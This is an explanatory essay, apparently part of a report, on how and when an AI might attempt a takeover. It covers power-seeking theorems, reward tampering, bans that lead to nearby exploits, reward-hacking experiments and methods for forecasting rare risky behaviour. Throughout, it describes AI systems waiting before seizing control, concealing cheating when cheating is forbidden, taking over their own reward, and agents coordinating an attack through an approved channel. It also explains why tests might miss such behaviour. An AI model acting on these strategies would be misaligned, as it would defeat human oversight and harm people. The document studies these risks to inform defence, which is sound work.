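An AI may not weigh its options in the way the inequality describes. For example, it may treat an inhibition as a rule that no gain can outweigh. It may also misjudge its chance of success. An overconfident AI would attempt a takeover too early, which would be dangerous but might give people a warning.

A single comparison also leaves out the option of waiting. Suppose the dissatisfied AI in the second row of the table has a 30% chance of success now. Trying now is worth 0.25 to it, more than the 0.1 it gets from behaving well. But if it expects a 90% chance next year, waiting and then trying is worth 0.85, so it behaves well for now. Good behaviour today therefore does not show that an AI prefers its harmless option in the long run. An AI that expects a newer model to replace it next month can't wait for a better chance.

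### What the power-seeking theorems prove

The usual reason to expect an AI to value a takeover is instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps with a wide range of goals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) presents the first formal theory of this tendency. It models worlds with a finite number of states, each of which carries a reward. The agent follows an optimal policy, one that no other policy can beat.

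For example, suppose an agent must end up permanently in one of three states, one of which is being switched off. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these states in six ways. Being switched off has the highest reward in two of them, and avoiding shutdown is optimal in the other four. If there were 1,000 final states with different rewards, avoiding shutdown would be optimal in 99.9% of the assignments.

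The theorems generalise this counting to every way of reassigning any reward function's rewards among the states. If one choice leads to a set of options that contains a copy of the options another choice leads to, then, under some further conditions, at least as many reassignments favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. In Pac-Man, for example, an agent that maximises its average reward over the long run will usually avoid dying, even though most of the reward functions counted look nothing like the game's score.

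Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [V\*(s) − R(s)]

Here V\*(s) is the most reward the agent could collect starting from s, R(s) is the reward for being in s, and γ is the weight the agent gives each step relative to the one before. The average runs over possible reward functions. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1 and γ is close to 1, a state from which the agent can reach only one final state has a power of 1/2. The power is 2/3 if the agent can choose freely between two final states, and 3/4 if it can choose among three.

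Even in this theory, the option that gives an agent more power is not always the best one. In one of the paper's examples, a route that keeps three final states open gives more power than a route to only two. But it is the best choice for only a third of random reward functions, because for the rest it is a detour.

The paper says its results do not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power. Real agents can rarely see the whole state of the world, and their learned policies are rarely optimal. The step from avoiding shutdown to gathering resources at other agents' expense is a conjecture. Developers also don't choose reward functions at random, and a trained agent may not adopt its reward function as its goal.

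The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that even a proof that power is useful would leave most of the argument for catastrophe still to be made. That argument must also show that AI systems would pursue power so far that they would permanently disempower humanity. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. In terms of the inequality, a proof that power is useful bears on ambition but not on inhibition.

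Thorstad also shows how much the theorems depend on how one counts states. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. By the same theorem, most reward functions now favour entering Dreamland. If that prediction is right, the danger has an easy fix. If it is wrong because a sensible agent would regard those states as much the same, then counting states is also a poor guide to how the agent would treat shutdown.

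This objection shows that the theorems can't be relied on to predict how particular AI systems will behave. Thorstad's argument that language models understand morality too well to pursue a goal regardless of the harm is less convincing. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused. But a model's answer to a question is weak evidence of what it will do as an agent, as AISI found with Claude Mythos 5.

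Turner has also moved away from optimal policies, and on his website, TurnTrout, he calls them a misleading way to think about alignment. His later paper with Prasad Tadepalli, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, finds that agents can be far from optimal and still tend to seek power. It is enough for their decision-making to be retargetable, which roughly means that changing a setting, such as the reward, can redirect it towards different outcomes. This makes the result more relevant to trained systems, but it still describes what happens across many possible settings and does not identify which ones training will produce.

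### An agent that takes over its own reward

Another argument starts from an agent's uncertainty about what its reward depends on. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an advanced agent might conclude that sending the reward itself satisfied people, and that no observation could refute this.

In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains this with an imaginary box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number, and a computer gives it to the agent as its reward. The agent can't tell from its experience whether its reward depends on the number on the box or the number the camera sees. It can find out by holding a different number on paper in front of the camera. The reward then matches the number on the paper,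 so an agent that wants the most reward over a long future should take control of what the camera sees and stop anyone from interfering.

The argument rests on six assumptions:

1. The agent can form hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person could.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It does not start out with a strong bias towards the explanation its designers intended.
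4. Testing the explanations costs it little.
5. Its range of actions is wide enough that some course of action would give it lasting control of its reward.
6. It can beat less capable opponents, including people, at any game that it is possible to win.

Such an agent would never stop trying to make its reward more secure. Cohen says it would act even to reduce its chance of losing the reward from one in a million to one in ten million, for instance by building defences against comets. It would end up competing with people for the energy they need to grow food.

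The argument does not apply to every agent. For a chess program, "I am rewarded for winning" is far simpler than any explanation involving a computer on Earth, so the third assumption fails. The fourth fails for an agent that maximises only its next few rewards, because an experiment would take up too much of that period. Cohen has also designed an agent for which the second fails, though he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy it.

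The fifth and sixth assumptions matter most to the agent's choice, because together they make the chance of success close to 1. The argument also concerns an agent that pursues reward far into the future, whereas the late o3 checkpoint was apparently trying to score well on a single task. Cohen and colleagues therefore describe an agent that developers would be unwise to build, but they do not show that current training produces it.

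### Why it matters how easy takeover would be

According to Carlsmith, much of the classic literature on AI risk describes a superintelligent AI that could take over very easily and by many different routes. If success is nearly certain, the AI can ignore how bad failure would be. If it has many routes, it can probably find one that breaks none of its inhibitions. The inequality for takeover then reduces to A > S, so even a slight preference for having control is enough.

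In Nick Bostrom's example, an AI told to make at least one paperclip takes over the world so that it can keep checking that the paperclip exists. Suppose the AI is already 99.9% sure the paperclip exists and cares about nothing else. If takeover is certain to work and has no drawbacks, the AI would prefer it even for the remaining 0.1%. But if an attempt carries a 1% risk that people will shut the AI down and destroy the paperclip, the AI does better not to try, because that risk is larger than the possible gain.

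Greater capability can therefore change an AI's choice without changing its values. If the chance of success rose to 93% for the satisfied AI in the table's first row, the plan would still be worth only 0.88 to it, less than the 0.9 it gets from behaving well. If it then found an equally likely plan to succeed that violated none of its inhibitions, takeover would be worth 0.93 and it would switch. Such a plan is easier to find when there are more workable plans. If each plan had an independent 1% chance of being acceptable to the AI, the chance of at least one being acceptable would be about 10% with ten plans and more than 99% with 500.

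Real takeover plans are not independent in this way, because a broad aversion to disempowering people would rule out all of them at once. An aversion only to lying or killing would not rule them all out, since a capable AI might find a plan that involved neither. The scope of an inhibition may therefore matter more than its strength.

Any single AI may also not have such an easy path. Carlsmith expects somewhat weaker AI systems to exist when the first superintelligent one appears, and to help people guard against it. But people would then depend on the weaker systems too, and the AI systems might join forces. They would need similar goals or a deal to do so, and sharing control would reduce what each could expect to gain.

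### The case for compromise

One critic of Carlsmith's framework argues that trade would usually serve an AI better than conquest, even if its values were very different from ours. An AI that wanted paperclips could sell its labour, grow rich legally and buy an enormous number of them. War destroys resources, and other AI systems would have reason to help defend against the attacker. The critic adds that people already live among others who don't fully share their values, and that conquest would be much more common if such differences were enough to cause it.

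If a successful takeover is worth 1 to an AI, a failed one 0 and lawful trade 0.5, then with an inhibition cost of 0.05 the AI would prefer takeover only if its chance of success were above 55%. If fighting would destroy a fifth of what the AI would gain, the chance would have to be above about 69%.

A common reply is that the critic has only denied that takeover would be easy. The critic disagrees, because even an easy takeover can be a bad choice if a peaceful life offers nearly as much. Another reply is that the Neanderthals died out even though they and modern humans also had reasons to trade and avoid fighting. The critic accepts that less capable populations sometimes disappear but denies that they normally do.

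The objection is strongest when AI systems and people have similar amounts of power. As the gap grows, people have less to offer in trade and less ability to do damage in a war. AI systems may also compromise only with each other. Cohen expects two equally advanced agents to cooperate to secure both their rewards and to leave people out. The lawful route also exists only if people let AI systems own property and keep what they earn, so its value depends partly on the law.

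The critic's argument is mainly about violent or unlawful takeovers. But an AI could accumulate wealth peacefully as part of a plan to gain control that people could never reverse. That would still be a takeover as defined here. If conflict is as wasteful as the critic believes, a patient AI that wants control has a good reason to seek it peacefully.

### One attempt and no rehearsal

An AI cannot learn to take over the world by trial and error, the way the boat in CoastRunners learned to circle its lagoon. As Cohen points out, people would switch off an agent that did anything alarming but fell short of a takeover, so a partly successful attempt would earn it less reward than not trying. The AI therefore has to predict that the complete plan would work, even though any partial attempts it has made have failed.

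An appendix by Turner and colleagues describes a world in which an agent has more actions than it could ever try, and only one action leads to each of two special outcomes. An optimal policy can go straight to either outcome, but an agent that starts with no knowledge and acts at random will almost certainly never find them. Similarly, there is some policy under which you would buy the winning lottery ticket, but its existence gives you no real power to win the lottery.

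An AI therefore needs an accurate model of the world, and small errors add up over a long plan. Suppose a takeover needs 20 steps, each with an independent 95% chance of working. The whole plan then has only a 36% chance of working. That is enough for the dissatisfied AI in the table's second row, which needs 15%. It is far too low for the satisfied AI in the first row, which would need each step to have about a 99.7% chance of working.

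The AI's foresight does not have to be perfect if it can recover from mistakes. If it could retry each of the 20 steps once without anyone noticing, and the retries were independent of the first tries, the plan's chance of success would rise from 36% to just over 95%. The AI could also practise many of the steps separately in ordinary training and work. The first Moon landing succeeded largely because engineers had tested most of its parts in advance.

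An AI would find it much harder to rehearse how people and their defences would respond to a real takeover attempt, because a realistic test could alert them. An AI that understood this would have reason to wait until it could predict their response well. Early attempts are therefore more likely to come from AI systems that overrate their chances, expect to lose their opportunity soon or have little to lose.

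## Whether people can foresee or block the strategies first

People who learn of a dangerous strategy in advance can forbid it, penalise it or remove whatever makes it possible. Forbidding it is usually quickest, but an optimiser will then look for the next best option.

### Why a ban may lead to a close relative

When people ban a strategy, an AI's next best option is often a very similar one that has most of the same advantages but falls just outside the ban. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article from Arbital, an online guide to AI alignment, illustrates this with Yudkowsky's example of an AI whose goal is human happiness.

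At first this AI can think only of pleasant ways to make people happy, such as telling jokes and taking out the rubbish. Its programmers make it more capable, and it starts planning to give people heroin. They notice in time and subtract 100 points from any outcome in which it does so. The AI becomes more capable again and turns to cocaine. The programmers then go through the official schedule of prohibited drugs and penalise each one. After the next improvement, the AI wants to research a new drug that isn't on the schedule. With invented scores, the two rounds look like this:

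| Option | Original score | After the heroin penalty | After penalties for every listed drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jokes and errands | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Heroin | 90 | −10 | −10 |
| Cocaine | 88 | 88 | −12 |
| A new, unlisted drug | 87 | 87 | 87 |

Both patches work as written, but each time the highest-scoring option becomes one the programmers had not ruled out. In later rounds, they forbid the AI to drug people by force, to pay others to do it, and to persuade people to take drugs. The AI goes back to taking out the rubbish, and the long series of successful patches makes it look safe. But it eventually becomes too capable for anyone to edit, and then it thinks of altering people's brains to produce their own opiates.

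The argument applies only if the AI searches for whatever achieves its goal, and if there are too many similar options for people to list. Noughts and crosses has few enough squares that designers could ban the centre and check every other square for an equivalent. The problem also disappears if designers can state exactly what they want. Chess programmers don't need to keep patching rules about which positions are good, because they can define checkmate.

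Arbital's *Edge instantiation* describes how the highest-scoring way to meet a goal tends to be an extreme one. Bill Hibbard suggested giving AI systems the goal of making people smile. Yudkowsky replied that such a system would fill space with molecule-sized smiley faces, because the smallest faces allow the largest number. As Stuart Russell has observed, maximising some features of a solution tends to push the features that the goal leaves out to extreme values. Banning one extreme solution may therefore produce another, rather than the ordinary one the designer wanted. For example, an AI told to fill a cauldron floods the workplace. If its designers forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms, it builds other machines to carry the water.

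A modest goal does not fully solve this. An AI whose goal is only to have four buckets of water in the cauldron might keep refilling it to raise the chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99%. But as in Bostrom's paperclip example, even a small risk of being shut down would outweigh that gain.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied in the article's comments that nobody is likely to build an AI that maximises something minus a list of penalties, because that design looks "totally doomed" for many other reasons. Yudkowsky expects advanced systems of any design to end up maximising something over a wide range of options. Current language models fit Christiano's view better, since they do not contain an explicit goal with a list of exceptions. But developers do train them against graders and then patch the graders, which is similar to adding exceptions to a goal. When Lyu and colleagues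 blocked the trick that had taken hold in two of their training runs, a different one soon replaced it. The replacement had to be a trick that the model already produced fairly often, whether or not it resembled the old one, so "nearest" may not be an accurate description of it.

### Whether an AI could learn the point of the bans

Stuart Armstrong's *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* proposes a remedy in which the AI treats bans as examples of a broader rule. A cleaning robot told not to break white vases, then blue ones, then red ones could infer that it should not break vases at all. Armstrong's harder case starts with bans on breaking vases, vacuuming the cat, using bleach on paintings and obeying drunk people. The hope is that an AI could infer from enough examples like these that it must not imprison small children. Armstrong left open whether this would work, and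 later commented that he no longer really agreed with the post.

There is some evidence that models can learn to avoid more than the specific behaviour that training penalises. Khalifa and colleagues penalised detected hacking during training on number puzzles. As they increased the penalty, the hacking rate also fell on programming tests that were not part of the training, from 38% to 15% on one set and from 14% to 3% on another.

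How developers teach a model to behave well seems to matter a great deal. Anthropic found that training a model on situations close to those in a test of harmful behaviour improved its results on that test but not on separate measures. Documents about the principles it should follow, and stories about AI systems behaving admirably, improved its behaviour even though they looked nothing like the tests. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing their intended values before the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had seen first. A set of examples therefore doesn't determine by itself what a model will learn, and explanations may help determine it.

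A comment on Armstrong's post raises a harder problem. Learning systems tend to prefer the simplest explanation that fits, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours. But if people reward an AI by pressing a button, the simplest explanation of its rewards may be that it should get the button pressed. An AI that reached this conclusion might understand the purpose of every ban and still use the bans only to learn what people check for.

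### What happened when researchers tried bans

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four open models on hard programming problems. The prompt described three ways to fool the grader, such as making the test program exit early and report success. They used five versions of the prompt, ranging from a request to cheat to a statement that only dangerously misaligned AI systems would cheat.

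Cheating emerged under all five versions, and almost every program that passed was a hack. The two versions that prohibited cheating delayed it and modestly reduced it, but they also made some models less likely to acknowledge it. Under a neutral prompt, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B acknowledged the trick in its written reasoning in 98% of its hacks. When told not to hack, it never acknowledged the trick. It still correctly identified the tricks as hacks in general questions, but when asked about using one itself, it often described this as a way to prevent hacking. Gemma-3-12B still acknowledged about 90% of its hacks under both prohibitions.

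Hu and colleagues' experiment was a severe test of bans because the models were small, honest solutions hardly ever passed, and the prompt that forbade the tricks also explained them. Training kept rewarding what the prompt prohibited, and over 500 steps this mostly overrode the ban. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that forbidding an exploit substantially reduced cheating in models that had already finished training. In Khalifa and colleagues' experiment, stricter wording in the prompt made training collapse, and the model stopped solving puzzles altogether. Developers can build the ban into the reward instead, but penalising the cheating they detect can teach a model to conceal it.

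In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when people keep adding bans. They built 72 simulated systems of rules on subjects such as airline tickets and drug patents. They based 32 of these on real regulations but removed amendments that had later closed loopholes. A model proposed plans, and a simulator scored the results. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, the researchers added a written patch to the rules that the model saw in the next round.

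The model rediscovered about 61% of the loopholes that the amendments had closed, without being told to look for loopholes. Making the penalties in the scoring up to 20 times larger delayed the first discovery, but the model still found most of the historical loopholes. Liu and colleagues ran the model on five of the systems for 100 rounds instead of 10. The best scores came early, but the model kept finding new loopholes. In the patent and credit card systems, it kept the same underlying exploit and reworded it to comply with the patches.

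The model could see every earlier patch, as Armstrong's robot would, but it was rewarded for finding plans that the patches didn't cover. Many of the patches were also poor, because they blocked the visible form of an exploit but not its mechanism. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against narrow patches than against well-designed rules. It was also a simulation with AI judges, so it provides little evidence of how easily models could exploit real institutions.

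Incomplete patching can still be worthwhile. In *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer doctors' requests, scoring its answers with marking schemes written by an AI. Before the model trained on each task, an adversary model wrote the most useless answer it could that would still score well. If an honest answer did not beat this one by a clear margin, the system revised the task and its marking scheme, up to twice. It kept a revision only if the useless answer scored lower relative to the honest one than before.

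Some marking schemes still had loopholes when training began, but the trained model scored 0.533 on a benchmark marked with doctors' own schemes, compared with 0.424 after training without any of these improvements. About a quarter of the gain came from the adversary, and the rest from other changes to how the AI wrote tasks and schemes. A remaining loophole here makes some answers worse, but an AI might need only one remaining route to succeed at takeover.

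### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

Someone playing chess against Stockfish can be almost certain of losing without knowing which moves will beat them. They can predict the result from past games. In the chess rating system, a player rated 400 points higher is expected to score about 10 points out of every 11, based on the ratings alone. Predicting the moves is much harder, because anyone who could always predict Stockfish's next move could play as well as Stockfish by making that move themselves.

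The same reasoning could justify expecting a vastly more capable AI to win a conflict with people, even if nobody can describe how. Asking someone to name the AI's plan is then a weak objection, because people could name the plan only if they could find it themselves. Arbital similarly argues that people can't verify that an advanced system is safe by trying to imagine everything it might do, because it would search more possibilities than they can.

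Defenders can learn from such a forecast that they are in danger, but not which permissions to remove, which computers to disconnect or which behaviour to monitor. Several details of the Hugging Face attack surprised even Cotra, who had studied AI takeover for years. Those details would have mattered to anyone trying to prevent the attack.

The comparison with chess also has two weaknesses as an argument that people would lose. Stockfish has played an enormous number of games, and there is no such record of AI systems attempting takeovers. The result in chess also depends on the starting position. A beginner who knows the standard method can win with a king and queen against Stockfish's lone king, without foreseeing its moves, because the method works against all of them. People choose many of an AI's starting conditions, including its access to networks, money and other computers, but they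 would have to make good choices before the AI could change those conditions itself.

### Looking for exploits before they spread

Developers can look for an exploit before training makes it common. The exposure audit used by Lyu and colleagues needs about 4,000 sampled answers, around 5% of what the model produces in one of their training runs. Deng and colleagues used their simulator to identify risky training problems and choose a safer order for training, which delayed the onset of hacking by 96.6%.

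However, an audit ranks only the flaws on its list. Lyu and colleagues looked for 14 kinds of worthless answer, all of which other researchers had already described, so their audit would not have detected a fifteenth kind if a model had found one.

Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, tried a method that doesn't need such a list. One model performs a task by following written instructions. A stronger model reads the attempts and their scores, then rewrites the instructions to raise the score. The method keeps the most successful versions and repeats the process many times. The first model's weights never change, so any improvement has to come from the instructions, which people can read.

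The researchers tried this on three tasks whose rewards had a known flaw:

- **Questions with hints.** Half of a set of multiple-choice questions contained a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and the reward went to the hinted answer.
- **Delusional users.** The model earned reward for agreeing with a user's delusion, but only if the user's history showed uncritical trust in AI.
- **Word chains.** The model had to link words through common phrases and criticise its own links. The grader read the criticism, so the model scored better if it kept quiet about weak links.

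They also trained the same model on these tasks with ordinary reinforcement learning. Among the versions that hacked often, the optimised instructions stated the trick more consistently than the reinforcement-learned models did in their written reasoning. In the task with delusional users, the reinforcement-learned model rarely explained why it corrected some users and agreed with others, while the optimised instructions described the strategy clearly. Having an AI editor delete the passages about cheating from the instructions reduced hacking and raised the true reward, although the flawed reward fell.

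The instructions also revealed features of the reward other than exploits. Many told the model to refer sceptical users to mental health professionals, because one scoring criterion favoured suggesting that users talk to a human. A developer could use the method to learn what a set of training tasks teaches before running the full training, which needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many attempts.

The method could miss something in several ways. The stronger models seemed reluctant to suggest cheating, so most of the experiments explicitly asked them to look for it. In two of the three tasks, no set of instructions earned as much reward as reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning may have found strategies that the instructions lacked. A few sets of instructions caused hacking without describing it. Instructions also don't need to mention what a model already does unprompted, so they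 might omit power-seeking if the model is already inclined to it. Biddulph and Carroll deliberately chose tricks simple enough for a model to carry out without written reasoning, and they do not extend their conclusions to more complex behaviour.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

Another approach is to estimate how a model will behave across far more queries than anyone can test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that a query can be risky even if the model answers it safely when tested. Their method has four steps:

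1. For each test query, measure the probability p that the model's response shows the unwanted behaviour.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit the straight line log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to the point where S is 1/n, which gives the likely score of the riskiest query among n.

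If the line is straight, −log p for the riskiest query shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose it halves, and the riskiest of 1,000 test queries produces the behaviour about once in 3,000 tries. A developer who tried each test query once would probably not see the behaviour. −log p for the riskiest query would be 8 in that test, 4 with 10,000 queries and 2 with 100,000. At 2, the riskiest query would produce the behaviour about 14% of the time.

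Jones and colleagues first applied the method to requests for help in making dangerous substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast how risky the riskiest of up to 90,000 queries would be. The forecast probability was within a factor of ten of the true one 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, underestimated the probability 72% of the time.

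They then tested power-seeking and related behaviour. They wrote 100,000 prompts that set Claude 3.5 Sonnet up as an assistant in various fields, and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one answer would, for example, increase its power. They forecast the highest probability that it would give to that answer, and were off by an average of 0.05. On questions where no test prompt had pushed the probability above one half, the average error was 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the simpler method. They acknowledge that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does in open-ended situations.

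The method assumes that the highest scores in deployment continue the pattern seen in the test. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found a case where this assumption failed. They gave eleven models real user prompts marked as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In an example they chose to illustrate a large error, the forecast made from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for 2,050 others.

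Forecasts can fail in this way when a rare kind of input is much riskier than the rest. In one of Schwarzer and Niekum's constructed tests, about one prompt in 300 was particularly dangerous. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. The line then described only the ordinary prompts, and extending it gave no information about the dangerous ones.

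Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the model so that the forecast becomes accurate. On the toxic prompts, a version of this training that barely changed the model cut the squared error to about a third. They warn that a model could learn to lower its risk scores without becoming safer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses the same branch of statistics to forecast the chance that at least one of n queries will exceed a chosen level of risk. It also assumes that the tested and deployed queries come from the same distribution.

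A real opportunity for takeover is likely to be a rare kind of input. An AI waiting for one might have almost no chance of misbehaving in any test, but could become much more likely to misbehave once it gained the access it needed. Extrapolating from earlier test scores would not predict that sudden increase. Such forecasts are more useful for failures that become gradually more likely across similar situations, as some forms of cheating do. Choosing a hinted answer or a power-seeking option on a questionnaire is also far simpler than carrying out a long plan against people who are trying to prevent it.

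### Closing a step that many strategies share

Defenders can block strategies they haven't foreseen if those strategies all depend on a step that defenders can prevent. Suppose an AI has 1,000 possible strategies, each with an independent 1% chance of success. If it could try them all, at least one would almost certainly work. But if every strategy requires the AI to copy itself to an outside computer, and people have a 99% chance of preventing all such copying, the chance that any strategy works is at most 1%.

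People can also block small-scale strategies without foreseeing them, by removing something the strategies need. In Thaman's tests, o3 cheated by copying from the grader's answer file. Keeping that file out of its reach would have prevented the copying, however the model came to think of it. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents needed an internet connection to carry out the attack and somewhere to leave messages to organise it. Reliable isolation would have prevented the attack even though its details surprised people.

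However, OpenAI had meant to isolate those agents, and they still communicated through the software store they used for their work. Arbital recommends allowing only approved kinds of action instead of trying to list the forbidden ones. This would stop many strategies that nobody has thought of, but OpenAI's agents communicated through an approved action. Developers therefore need to test what agents can do with each permission beyond its intended use.

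Liu and colleagues found some evidence that apparently different exploits can share a weak point. They tested strategies from several search methods against the same growing set of patches. Many strategies from evolutionary search seemed independent but failed quickly as the patches accumulated. Those from reinforcement learning lasted noticeably longer. Stronger optimisation may therefore find strategies that depend less on any one step, which would make a single barrier less effective at blocking many of them.

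Some steps towards a takeover are also hard to block without giving up the benefits of AI. A company can keep an agent off the internet while the agent solves programming problems, but not while it deals with customers or negotiates with suppliers. An agent that has to persuade people for its work could also try to persuade them to remove its other restrictions. Safeguards against this would have to include limits on what any one person can authorise.
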